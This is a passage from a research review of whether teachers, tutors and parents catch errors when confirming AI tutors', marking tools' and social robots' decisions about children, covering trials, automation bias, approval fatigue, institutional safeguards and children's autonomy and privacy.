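The trial's registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), describes some improvements on the earlier design. Each pupil gets the same kind of help throughout, and the main outcome is a standardised maths test. Eedi planned to share results in summer 2026 but had apparently not published them by early December.

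No published trial seems to have compared the same AI tutor with and without an adult approving its messages. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces trials in England for 2027, but these concern guided and standard AI use and pupils' decisions about when to rely on AI.

### What can AI tutors do without message-by-message approval?

Trials of AI tutors that reply directly to pupils give some indirect evidence. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, which gives pupils practice and feedback for GCSE science, part of the exams that English pupils usually take at 16. For four weeks, pupils in Years 9 and 10 either did a half-hour Medly activity each week or spent the same time revising however they liked.

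The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 on the final test and the comparison group averaged 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.48). The comparison was fairly demanding, because some pupils in the comparison group used established revision websites. But 30.7% of the 929 pupils who started never took the final test, and more of them dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. If the weakest or least motivated pupils left one group more often than the other, the result could overstate or understate Medly's effect.

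Adults did check one thing in this trial, the marking of the final tests. AI software marked them, and then each class teacher reviewed the marks, changed any they disagreed with and approved them. This applies the double-check principle to a task that suits it, since the teacher can read the same answers as the software. But if teachers knew which pupils had used Medly, their changes might have favoured one group, so the check isn't a perfect safeguard for research.

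Adults can also limit what an AI tutor does before anyone uses it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of trials, describes an experiment with 839 Turkish high school students. Those who practised maths with plain GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower in an exam where AI wasn't allowed. Students who used a version instructed to act as a tutor scored only 0.01 lower. The instructions seem to have prevented nearly all the harm without anyone approving individual replies, although these students did no better in the exam than those without AI.

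Comparisons of AI and human tutors have produced conflicting results. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. The behaviour of people preparing for graduate school is also a poor guide to how a 13-year-old will behave unsupervised.

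### What can a teacher see on a dashboard?

A teacher with 28 pupils can't read every message, so many platforms offer a dashboard. Eedi's dashboard shows misconceptions for the whole class and for each pupil, along with measures of effort and proficiency.

Dashboards can help teachers decide which pupils to help first. Gurung and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Holstein's team, in which a tool directed teachers to the pupils who most needed support. Classes that used the tool did better on a later test than classes taught as usual. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a research brief from a Stanford centre, covers tools that flag struggling students or tutors so that a coach can step in.

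Such flags depend on the platform's own estimates, so they help teachers find children whom the platform rates too low but not those it rates too high. The child who guessed two answers appears on the dashboard at 96%, so a teacher who visits only the pupils marked in red will miss that child. To find children rated too high, a teacher could pick a few "mastered" pupils at random each week and ask each of them a new question.

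A single percentage also doesn't show how the child reached it. With the numbers used earlier, a child who answers two questions correctly gets 0.96, and a child who gets one wrong and then three right gets 0.97. The teacher might want to know why the second child's first answer was wrong. A teacher who has to confirm a mastery decision therefore needs to see the child's answers and any hints the child used.

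### Tutors who work alongside the software

In combined human and AI tutoring, pupils practise on a platform while a person follows their progress and helps when needed. The person rarely approves the platform's decisions, but can notice when they don't suit the child. *Brief but Impactful* (2026) describes a programme in which 17 university students tutored 191 American pupils over Zoom while the pupils used the MATHia platform. The tutors were told to go first to pupils who were idle or making little progress. Pupils could also raise a virtual hand to get help, even if the software indicated that they were doing fine.

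Gurung and colleagues followed a similar programme for a school year. They compared 356 seventh-graders who used i-Ready with remote tutors with 317 from the previous year who had used it alone. In a typical weekly session, each pupil got five to eight minutes of a tutor's time. By the end of the year, the tutored pupils were working on i-Ready lessons 0.36 grade levels ahead of the previous year's group.

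The tutored pupils' state test scores were no better overall, which is a reason not to rely on a platform's own measure of progress. However, practice seemed to help tutored pupils more. Each additional 3.3 hours on i-Ready was associated with a gain of 0.28 standard deviations on the state test for them, compared with 0.06 for the rest. Pupils weren't randomly assigned, and those who practised more may have differed in other ways.

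The 2026 study tested whether tutors or pupils should start the conversation. It covered 635 pupils at one American middle school who used IXL without tutors in the autumn and with remote tutors in the spring. Each tutor checked in on about four pupils who had scored below the median on the previous year's state test. A single tutor waited for requests from about ten pupils above the median.

In the spring, time on task was 25% higher than in the autumn, and growth on a standardised test was 61% higher. Gurung and colleagues adjusted for pupils' normal growth at each time of year, but the school had no untutored group in the spring, so other changes could have contributed. Pupils just below the median, whom tutors approached, did about as well as those just above it, who had to ask for help. Borderline evidence suggested that being approached helped the weakest pupils more.

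Disabled pupils may also benefit. *AI Articles*, a reading list on accessibility from A11y for Children Group, summarises a study in two low-income American middle schools, which found that combined tutoring improved learning for all students, including those with disabilities.

A person beside the child could be especially useful when the platform's assumptions don't fit that child. Suppose a child with a motor impairment knows how to add fractions but taps the wrong answer 30% of the time. They would get two questions in a row right only 49% of the time, compared with 81% for a child who taps the wrong answer 10% of the time. The platform would keep giving them exercises they don't need, but a tutor who saw them miss the button would understand why they got the question wrong.

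The software can also advise the tutor instead of talking to the child. In a randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool suggested replies to human maths tutors during live sessions. The National Student Support Accelerator reports an average improvement of 9 percentage points for students whose tutors were less skilled. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. The tutor still has to judge each suggestion, but none reaches the child unless the tutor chooses to send it.

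*When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the strongest results so far come from tools of this kind. One reason may be that these tools don't depend on a child choosing to use the software.

### Do children use AI tutors when no adult helps them?

Many teachers and tutors barely confirm what a learning platform decides. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), Robinson, Gormley and colleagues ran two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 American elementary school pupils. Some pupils worked on the platform alone. The others worked in groups of two to five with a human tutor, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading.

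| | After-school programmes | School-day sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | Programme staff | Middle school pupils |
| Pupils without a tutor who never used the platform | 39% | 47% |
| Average weekly use without a tutor | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a tutor | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |
| Extra stories read with a tutor | 71% | 80% |

The provider recommended at least 30 minutes a week, and pupils were supposed to have two half-hour sessions. Pupils with a tutor spent more time on the platform, even though check-ins and reflection took up about half of each session. But the extra practice totaled less than two hours over the study, and reading scores didn't improve. Carly Robinson, the lead researcher, told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that having access to an AI tutor isn't the same as using it.

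Langreo lists among the brief's findings that human oversight helps engagement but not achievement. The word "oversight" overstates what the tutors did in these trials. They didn't check whether the platform had chosen the right story or judged a child's reading correctly, and in one district they were children themselves. The trials show that company and encouragement can get children to practise a little more, but they provide no evidence about whether confirming a platform's decisions works.

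Teachers who assign the work may get more children to do it. In the Arizona district that used Goblins, half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, and the tool seemed to reach some pupils with disabilities and English learners, who are often hard to engage. Pupils who solved at least two a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end maths test than similar pupils who solved fewer, though they may simply have been more motivated. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, close to the 5% of students who, Barshay notes, typically use educational software as much as its makers recommend.

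Low use also affects what an adult can confirm. In Robinson and colleagues' trials, the pupils who never used the platform were more likely to be low achievers or to receive special education services. Schools are also most likely to be considering extra support or a different group for these children. If a platform starts every child's mastery estimate at 0.50, the estimate for a child who never logs in stays there, well below the threshold for mastery. On a dashboard, that child could look just like one who has tried and failed, so a teacher should check how many questions a child has answered before confirming any decision about them.

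## Do adults catch the errors they are asked to catch?

Adults catch some of a machine's errors and miss many others. Two experiments from 2026 come closest to testing this in education. In both, researchers showed people with teaching experience deliberately wrong marks or scores and recorded their responses. No published study seems to have done the same with a social robot for children. The nearest evidence is the first SPARC test, in which supervisors let through a third to a half of a robot's random actions.

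### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI system

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 teachers in ordinary Greek schools. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too harsh for some of the exercises, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too generous for the others, which had one right answer and deserved a 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had. All the teachers then gave their own mark.

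When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39-point average for colleagues' suggestions. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

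A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 would have been three points off. Teachers left roughly half of that error in place whoever had supposedly made it, even though they could have found the fair mark by counting the right answers. They left somewhat more of it when the mark was labelled as coming from an AI. No group marked the same work without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from seeing the 5.

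The stakes were also low, since the pupil was imaginary and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Teachers might be more careful when marking their own pupils' work, though their attention might slip over the last few scripts in a pile.

Younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers were the most likely to leave a harsh AI mark unchanged. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash University's *AI blind spot*. A school that needs someone to supervise new software might well choose one of these teachers.

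Disliking AI didn't seem to help teachers catch errors either. Their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, according to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module about the experiment.

If teachers treat placements in the same way, they will be worst at correcting the mistakes that put a child in too low a group, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Planted errors in AI scores

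Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI system's scores for teaching videos by changing some scores by at least two points on a scale of 1 to 5. Twelve raters with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each on the same scale for ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. The researchers warned the raters that the system could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

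On average, the raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors in the analysis. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores.

| Type of planted error | Share the raters caught |
|---|---|
| Two points off | 29% |
| Three points off | 41% |
| Four points off | 55% |
| Too generous | 51% |
| Too harsh | 40% |

Raters missed nearly half of the four-point errors, the largest possible on this scale, which turn the worst score into the best or the reverse. As in Greece, they were worse at spotting harsh errors than generous ones, though there were only 17 harsh and nine generous errors.

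In the earlier cost-benefit formula, these rates give d = 0.44 and f = 0.10. If a missed error and a mistaken correction do equal harm and checking takes no time, the check helps only when the system is wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. Some AI marking is already wrong less often than that. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), independent reviewers judged 10.67% of the AI system's evaluations of 3,851 answers to be incorrect. If checkers like these raters reviewed such marks, they would do more harm than good unless missing an error was about twice as bad as changing a correct mark.

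This calculation is rough because a teacher who disagrees with a score won't necessarily overrule it. The teacher can look at the work again before changing anything.

The raters also missed an error that the AI system flagged. One biology video placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

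Subject knowledge matters for lesson material too. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes a teacher who generated a 12-question test and found that only three or four of the questions matched the textbook. Another teacher warned that AI can present incorrect content in a polished structure, and that a colleague without a grounding in the subject would pass it on. These accounts come from teachers who noticed a problem, so they don't show how many problems teachers miss.

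### Do people trust machines too much or too little?

Automation bias is common in experiments but not universal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own job, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent. The Greek experiment falls between these cases because the teachers knew the task well but nothing depended on their answers.

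People can also trust a machine too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The rate of automation bias was 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among the public, but the cadets' training did not seem to make them more willing to accept good advice.

*AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 273 trainee teachers revised a maths learning goal after receiving feedback on it. They were poor at guessing whether an expert, another trainee or a language model had written the feedback. How much of it they used depended on its quality, not on who they thought had written it. This is encouraging, but using good advice on your own work is different from finding a mistake in a pupil's mark.

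### What happens when errors are rare?

Dong and colleagues altered 34 of 120 scores, so their raters encountered errors far more often than most real checkers would. In the LearnLM trial, the 3,617 drafts contained five known factual errors, or about one in 723. The 17 tutors averaged about 213 drafts each. Even if each error went to a different tutor, 12 tutors encountered none of them.

Five is probably an undercount, but even with 25 errors, the average tutor would have met only one or two in seven weeks.

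If one tutor caught 90% of factual errors and another caught 10%, at a rate of one error in 723 drafts, the first would correct an average of 0.27 errors in 213 drafts and the second 0.03. Their approval rates would be almost identical. At the trial's pace, each tutor would need more than four years to see ten real errors, which is still too few to measure either one's catch rate precisely.

A high approval rate therefore fits both a good system and an inattentive checker. Agilix Labs' marking software applies the double-check principle, since no grade reaches a student until a teacher approves it. *BusyBee Reaches 3 Million K-12 Submissions* (2026) reports that the share of suggested grades teachers approved without edits rose from 48% to 63% in a year. The company presents this as growing trust, which is the more flattering explanation. The suggestions may have improved, or teachers may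 have started using the software for easier assignments, but they may also have stopped reading so closely.

Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Their evidence comes mostly from outside education, including software developers. No study seems to have followed teachers for months to see whether they begin to catch fewer errors.

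The LearnLM tutors had a reason to keep reading the drafts, because they found something to change in about a quarter of them. If later models need fewer changes, tutors may become more likely to miss the rare factual error.

### Laux's case for distrusting the checker

Johann Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that human overseers can fail because they lack the competence to judge a system or because they have the wrong incentives.

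Adults may lack the competence to catch an AI system's errors, partly because organisations usually introduce AI for tasks where it outperforms people, then ask people to correct it. A teacher may be less accurate than the software on average but still have to recognise when it is wrong.

Working conditions and incentives can undermine competent checkers too. Overseers may have too little time to form their own view, or become tired and bored. Outside auditors may go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. A teacher with 28 placements to confirm on a Friday afternoon has a reason to approve them quickly.

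Laux takes his remedy from democratic theory. Democracies limit officials' terms and let courts review their decisions because officials can fail, and these safeguards make it more reasonable to trust officials. He proposes designing oversight of AI on the same assumption, that overseers can fail too. The school examples below are illustrations.

| Principle | What it could mean for a school | Drawback |
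|---|---|---|
| Justification | Before using a placement tool, the school shows that its teachers can catch the tool's errors | People may disagree about which placements are wrong |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors change every few years | New auditors know less about the system |
| Collective decisions | Three people decide together whether to act on a disability flag | Groups can amplify errors as well as correct them |
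| Limited powers | Separate bodies audit the software and check each other's work | Some power may move to a less skilled body |
| Accountability | Families can appeal, and careless overseers can face consequences | Families need to know how the check worked |
| Transparency | The school publishes how it checks decisions and how often the checks catch errors | The information has to make sense to people without training |

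Laux expects these principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence. He also notes that combining two people's judgements usually adds little accuracy, and suggests adding a third person if accuracy is the aim. If a teacher and a school psychologist must both agree on a disability flag, each can block the other's mistakes but can't outvote the other.

The principles are arguments about good institutions, not results from trials. The first is probably the most useful for schools because it would require them to measure whether their checks work. The Greek experiment suggests that schools shouldn't assume their checks work, even when teachers have the right answers in front of them.

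### Who takes the blame?

A teacher who confirms a wrong placement can end up in the "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a mistake they had little chance of noticing. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control. Parents may believe a teacher examined the decision when the teacher saw only a percentage and a button.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use four conditions for effective oversight, from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs:

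- the power to change the outcome
- enough knowledge to recognise a problem
- control over their own actions, which exhaustion can weaken
- the motivation to do the job properly.

These conditions also help to decide who deserves the blame. The child who guessed two answers appeared on the dashboard at 96%. If the platform hid the individual answers, the teacher did not know enough to question the result, and the company that designed the display bears much of the responsibility. If the head allowed ten seconds per decision, the school is also partly responsible. If the teacher had the answers and enough time but approved the whole list without reading it, it is fair to blame the teacher.

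Laux raises the possibility of holding overseers liable when they negligently or intentionally fail in their role. Liability could encourage care, but without the four conditions it would punish teachers for choices made by the school or the software company.

A human check might also protect the company from liability. Laux notes that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the Commission later withdrew, appeared not to apply when a human overseer came between the system's output and the damage. Under a rule like that, having a teacher sign off on the output could make it harder for a family to claim against the company.

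### What else does a check provide?

Adults who check a system also contribute knowledge of the child. Very few of the LearnLM tutors' edits corrected a factual error, so counting the errors they caught would miss nearly all of their work. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a school pilot in which teachers edited AI feedback and dealt with mismatches between its comments and its grades. Such mismatches may confuse pupils, for example when warm praise comes with a low grade.

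Some experimental evidence supports the value of this extra knowledge, though it comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists a case's context improved their performance, while giving them AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. For a teacher, context might mean knowing that a pupil had been ill or had missed the lesson on fractions.

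Another defence of checking is that it keeps adults skilled in case the software fails or the school stops using it. The evidence for this is mixed. Some tutors who reviewed LearnLM's drafts said they had learned new ways to question pupils from them. But Mitchell and colleagues revive Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to take over. Approving marks is probably a poor substitute for marking. A teacher who marks a few scripts from scratch each week would get more practice and would have their own marks to compare with the software's.

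Requiring a teacher to approve every decision beforehand also settles who is responsible for it, but a school could do this just by naming a teacher to explain and reconsider decisions.

### Which improvements have evidence behind them?

A school or company can plant known errors in the queue and count how many the checkers catch. Dong and colleagues show that this can measure how well a check works, but they didn't test whether it makes people more attentive. A small number of planted errors is unreliable for judging individuals, because a checker who catches half of all errors could easily catch anywhere from two to eight out of ten. It makes more sense to pool the results for a team. If an adult approves a planted error, the software must remove it before it reaches a child.

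*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests showing people the AI system's decision only at the end, so that it influences their own decision less. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the raters scored the videos before seeing the AI scores and seldom changed their own scores afterwards, whether the AI score was right or wrong. But no group saw the AI scores first, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order helped.

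Evidence from medicine suggests that asking people to make their own judgement before they see AI advice does not fully prevent errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts gave their own estimate first. In 560 assessments with AI support, the advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements but abandon 38 right ones.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer also takes nearly as long as doing the task without AI. That may be acceptable when checking a disability flag, but it would remove most of the time saved by automatic marking.

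**Reviewing only uncertain or serious cases.** *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course in which AI marked scanned tests and flagged uncertain marks for human review, but it doesn't test how well the reviewers did. The calculation from the planted-error rates still supports this approach. In the earlier placement example, 30% of the low-confidence recommendations were wrong, well above the 18.5% error rate needed for a check to help. Only 5% of the other recommendations were wrong.

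Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving each case either to a radiologist or to AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists learn to combine AI predictions with their own information properly. A school could apply this by having teachers decide the placements for which the platform's confidence is low, without seeing its recommendation. The school should still check a random sample of the high-confidence placements.

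In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about checking fewer answers, concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses, but the workshops didn't measure which method caught the most errors.

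Experts in the pathology experiment abandoned a correct judgement about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. No study in education seems to have varied the number of decisions per teacher and counted the errors teachers missed. Limiting that number is still reasonable, because nobody can properly check a mark against a child's work in a few seconds.

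General warnings about AI may not help much. According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, Puppart and Aru found that a short AI-literacy lesson didn't significantly reduce students' over-reliance, but made them ignore correct recommendations more often. The module suggests a narrower habit of checking an AI system's negative verdicts against the original work. This targets the errors that the Greek teachers were least likely to correct, though nobody has tested whether it works.

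A better tool might reduce teachers' errors more than a warning would. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) registered a trial to test whether guidance from AI reduces these errors. The trial compares marking without AI, with ordinary AI, and with AI trained to give guidance.

Adults need real authority to overrule the system, but that authority isn't enough. The Greek teachers could enter any mark they liked without having to persuade a manager, and they still left about half of the harsh error in place.

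The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment outside education in which people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. The 2,784 participants were reviewing the suggestions while labelling data. A school could therefore require a short reason for approving a placement as well as for rejecting one, for example by citing the piece of the child's work that best supports the decision.

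## Who should do the checking, and what say does the child have?

A parent, a teacher and a therapist can spot different mistakes in the same recommendation. They also see the child at different times, and each may want things from a robot or platform that the child doesn't want.

| Adult | What they usually know best | When they are usually there | What they may want that the child doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
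| Parent | The child's fears, interests, health and home life | Evenings and weekends, around work and chores | Half an hour of quiet, or results that reassure the family |
| Teacher | The subject, and what most children of that age can do | Lessons, shared with the rest of the class | A calm class, or groups that are easy to teach |
| Therapist | The child's condition and the purpose of each exercise | Appointments, perhaps once a week | More practice of a skill that the child finds tiring or pointless |

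Suppose the fractions platform recommends a lower group for a ten-year-old. The teacher can see that the child's written work is better than the score suggests. A parent may know that the child did the exercises while ill, and an occupational therapist may know that the child often taps the wrong button. Only one adult needs to confirm the decision, but that adult should ask the others what they know.

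Conflicts of interest are harder to spot, because adults can easily believe that what suits them also suits the child. A parent cooking dinner may want the robot to carry on for ten more minutes with a bored child. A teacher may find it convenient to accept a disruptive pupil's placement in a lower group. A therapist may want an autistic teenager to practise eye contact that the teenager finds unpleasant.

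Therapists have the training to judge an exercise, but checking software can get in the way of therapy. Cesaroni, Pasqua and colleagues (2025), in *A Participatory Strategy for AI Ethics in Education and Rehabilitation*, discussed this with six clinicians in Rome while developing ARTIS, an AI program for children who struggle to understand what they read. The researchers concluded that clinicians must be able to step in, but that if they have to do so too often, the session could become mainly about managing the software.

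A parent may be in the therapy room too. In *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot‑Assisted Autism Therapy*, Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues (2022) studied 16 autistic children to learn what a parent's presence adds, which researchers knew little about at the time.

### How much checking do parents want to do?

In *SET-PAiREd*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked parents this question in 20 American homes with children aged three to five. They built a system in which a robot and a parent share the work of reading a picture book with a child. For each page, a language model writes a multiple-choice question, an explanation of the answer, and some encouragement or a fun fact. The parent can edit any of this, request a new version, or skip the review and start reading. During the session, the parent can do everything, lead with the robot's help, let the robot lead, or hand over completely.

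Each visit lasted two and a half hours. Parents first described real situations in which they had more or less skill, energy and time. In one example, the parent had energy and the children were behaving well, but the lawn needed mowing. The parents then reviewed questions for two books and read with their child and the robot. Partway through each book, a researcher gave them a different situation, and they adjusted the robot's role to suit it.

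The table shows how many parents Ho and colleagues list for each main choice. Some parents gave more than one answer.

| Parent's situation | Main choices |
|---|---|
| Time and energy | Share the session with the robot (8), or run it themselves and use the AI's questions as prompts (7) |
| Time but little energy | Share the session (8), or let the robot do everything while they stay nearby (7) |
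| Energy but no time | Let the robot do everything (9) |
| Neither | Much the same as when they had no time |

Parents' willingness to review the questions also depended on their time and energy. With enough of both, eight would edit the questions in detail. When short of either, nine would skim them and six would use them without review. Two would not use the system.

Parents are therefore least likely to review the content when they are least likely to be in the room. A tired parent who skips the review can still hear a bad question if they sit beside the child, but if they leave, no adult is checking the content.

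Three parents' sensible solution was to reuse activities they had already reviewed. One mother said she would choose something her son had done before, "so I don't have to supervise it". A designer could build this in by letting the robot run unsupervised only with approved activities. The child would get more repetition, but the parent could do the checking in advance, when they have time. Ho and colleagues suggest giving hurried parents a short summary to review, and making the AI's questions good enough to need little oversight. Better questions would help, but someone would still need to check them.

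When parents did review the questions, they used knowledge the software lacked. One realised that a question about front and back legs would confuse her daughter, because the picture showed the animal from the front. Another noticed that their child didn't yet know uppercase from lowercase letters.

Parents can also misjudge their own child. After the reading session, they rated their children's ability in more advanced maths and their awareness of the sounds in words higher than they had before. Ho and colleagues conclude that parents tend to underestimate their children in these areas. The researchers didn't test the children independently, but the result suggests that some parents would remove questions their child could answer. Fourteen of the 20 parents also said they struggled with some part of teaching, such as explaining ideas or thinking of good questions.

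These were mostly parents' predictions about what they would do, made during a single visit. Seventeen of the 20 parents were mothers, and 80% of the families earned at least $100,000 a year. Parents with less money or less predictable working hours might have even less time to review a robot's questions.

### What worries parents and teachers?

In *Parent and Educator Concerns on the Pedagogical Use of AI-Equipped Social Robots*, Perella-Holfeld, Sallam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 197 parents and 199 educators from 36 countries. Each participant imagined a boy or girl called Alex, aged either seven or 16. Parents pictured Alex with a talking robot at home, and educators in a classroom.

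Both groups thought such robots could be useful, with an average rating of 4.6 out of 7. Their concern about privacy was stronger, at 5.7, and didn't clearly differ between the groups. Most were uncomfortable with storing any of a child's conversations in the cloud. On average, participants leaned towards not believing a manufacturer's promise that conversations would never leave the robot. They agreed strongly, at 6.4, that Alex should learn what the robot can and can't do.

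Educators were generally more cautious than parents. They were more concerned about robots in each room the survey mentioned, though both groups worried most about bathrooms and bedrooms. When invited to comment further, 140 educators raised concerns, compared with 61 parents. Privacy came up most often, followed by children's social and emotional development. Perella-Holfeld and colleagues suggest that educators are more protective because they follow professional rules and look after many children at once. The two groups also imagined different settings, which could explain part of the gap.

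Alex's gender affected some answers. Parents who imagined a seven-year-old boy worried more about cognitive development than parents who imagined a girl of the same age. Educators worried more about a seven-year-old girl's social and emotional development than a boy's. The survey described the boy and girl in the same way, so assumptions about gender might also lead adults who check a robot's decisions to be stricter with one child than another.

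In their comments, some parents and educators also asked for supervision, where an adult is present, and some asked for monitoring, where an adult uses tools to watch or filter conversations. The two groups asked for supervision equally often. Nine parents and five educators asked for monitoring, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference between the groups. Monitoring is probably easier for a busy parent, but it intrudes more on a child who thinks the conversation is private.

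### The objection from autonomy

If one person must confirm a decision about another, the second person may lose a choice they could have made for themselves. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* gives examples, though the people in it were older adults with cognitive impairment, not children. One man with mild impairment wanted to change the time of a reminder, but the system wouldn't let him without scanning a second person's face. Another objected to having to consult his family about things he could decide alone: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

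Caregivers usually valued such checks because they reduced risk, and people with severe impairment might need that protection. The main problem was applying the same rule to people with mild impairment.

A seven-year-old can't make this man's argument, because it relies on an adult's right to run their own life unless others have a good reason to take decisions away from them. Children gain that authority gradually, and parents legitimately make many decisions for them. But a single rule for all children would repeat the mistake in the study. A 15-year-old who needs a parent's approval to change a reminder to study has much the same complaint as the man with the face scan.

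Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, children who can form their own views have the right to express them on matters that affect them, and adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* applies this to digital technology, including robots and AI. It calls on governments to make parents aware of the need to respect children's growing autonomy and privacy, and to ensure that companies consider children's views when developing products.

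The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 4 (2016) on the right to inclusive education* states that the right to education belongs to the learner, not the parent, and that parents' responsibilities are subordinate to the child's rights. The committee also warns that the education of disabled people too often starts from assumptions about what they can't do. General comments interpret treaties and don't bind governments by themselves, but this one raises a problem for the double-check principle. If a parent rejects extra reading support out of embarrassment, the principle treats the refusal as valid, even though the child loses the support.

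The double-check principle includes nothing about the child's view. A platform could recommend moving a child to a lower group, and a teacher could confirm the move after carefully examining the evidence. This would fully satisfy the principle even if the child found out only when sent to a different room.

### Checking as surveillance

To check what a robot and a child say to each other, an adult has to listen to the conversation or read it. One participant in Perella-Holfeld and colleagues' survey objected that monitoring a child's conversations with a robot at home was too intrusive for a healthy family relationship. The paper also cites earlier research in which children under 13 were fairly positive about parents monitoring their technology, while older children could see too much monitoring as an invasion of privacy.

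Monitoring can also change what people say. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, one man said the system told him it was recording, so "I don't dare to say everything." A teenager might likewise stop asking about sex, bullying or a parent's drinking. Keeping the monitoring secret would avoid this, but it would mean deceiving the child.

Sometimes a parent is the wrong person to read the conversation. If a child tells a robot that their father hits them, sending the father a transcript could put the child in more danger. The alert needs to go to someone outside the home, such as the school's child protection officer. A robot that a family buys for itself may have no such person to contact.

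Some checks need much less surveillance than others. A parent can approve stories in advance without seeing what the child says later. A teacher who confirms a change of maths group needs to see the child's maths answers, but not what the child told the platform about falling out with a friend. Adults can also limit conversation alerts to signs of serious danger, although the software still has to scan every conversation. The child should always know who can read what they say.

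### The case for protection

Defenders of adult confirmation can reply that young children can't judge many of the risks. A four-year-old doesn't know what a company might do with a recording. Protection can also preserve a child's later freedom. A pupil wrongly kept in a low group for two years may have fewer courses to choose from at 16.

Removing the adult wouldn't necessarily give the child more control. If teachers stopped confirming maths groups, the platform would choose the group using a company's rules. A ten-year-old would have no more say than before and would lose the person most able to argue for them. The autonomy objection is therefore a good reason to involve the child in important decisions, but a weak reason to leave those decisions to software.

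In *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, Zhao warns that adults can hold children back by assuming they can decide very little, or overlook their vulnerability by letting them decide everything. Zhao distinguishes proxy agency, where someone acts on a child's behalf, from co-agency, where others support the child in acting. A teacher who approves a child's move to a new maths group without consulting the child is acting as a proxy. If they go over the child's wrong answers together and discuss the move, that is closer to co-agency, and the teacher may also learn why the child made those mistakes.

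### How could the child's say grow?

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asks governments to respect children's "evolving capacities", their gradual gains in skill, understanding and independence. It notes that these capacities develop unevenly. A five-year-old can tell whether a robot is boring years before they can understand data storage, so a child's say should depend on the decision as well as their age. The table is an invented example of how a family or school might arrange this.

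| Decision | At about five | At about ten | At about 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to continue a robot session | The child can stop it | The child can stop it or choose another activity | The child decides |
| Whether to move to a lower maths group | An adult asks how the child finds the work | The child sees the reasons and can ask for a new test | The child can delay the move until another teacher reviews it |
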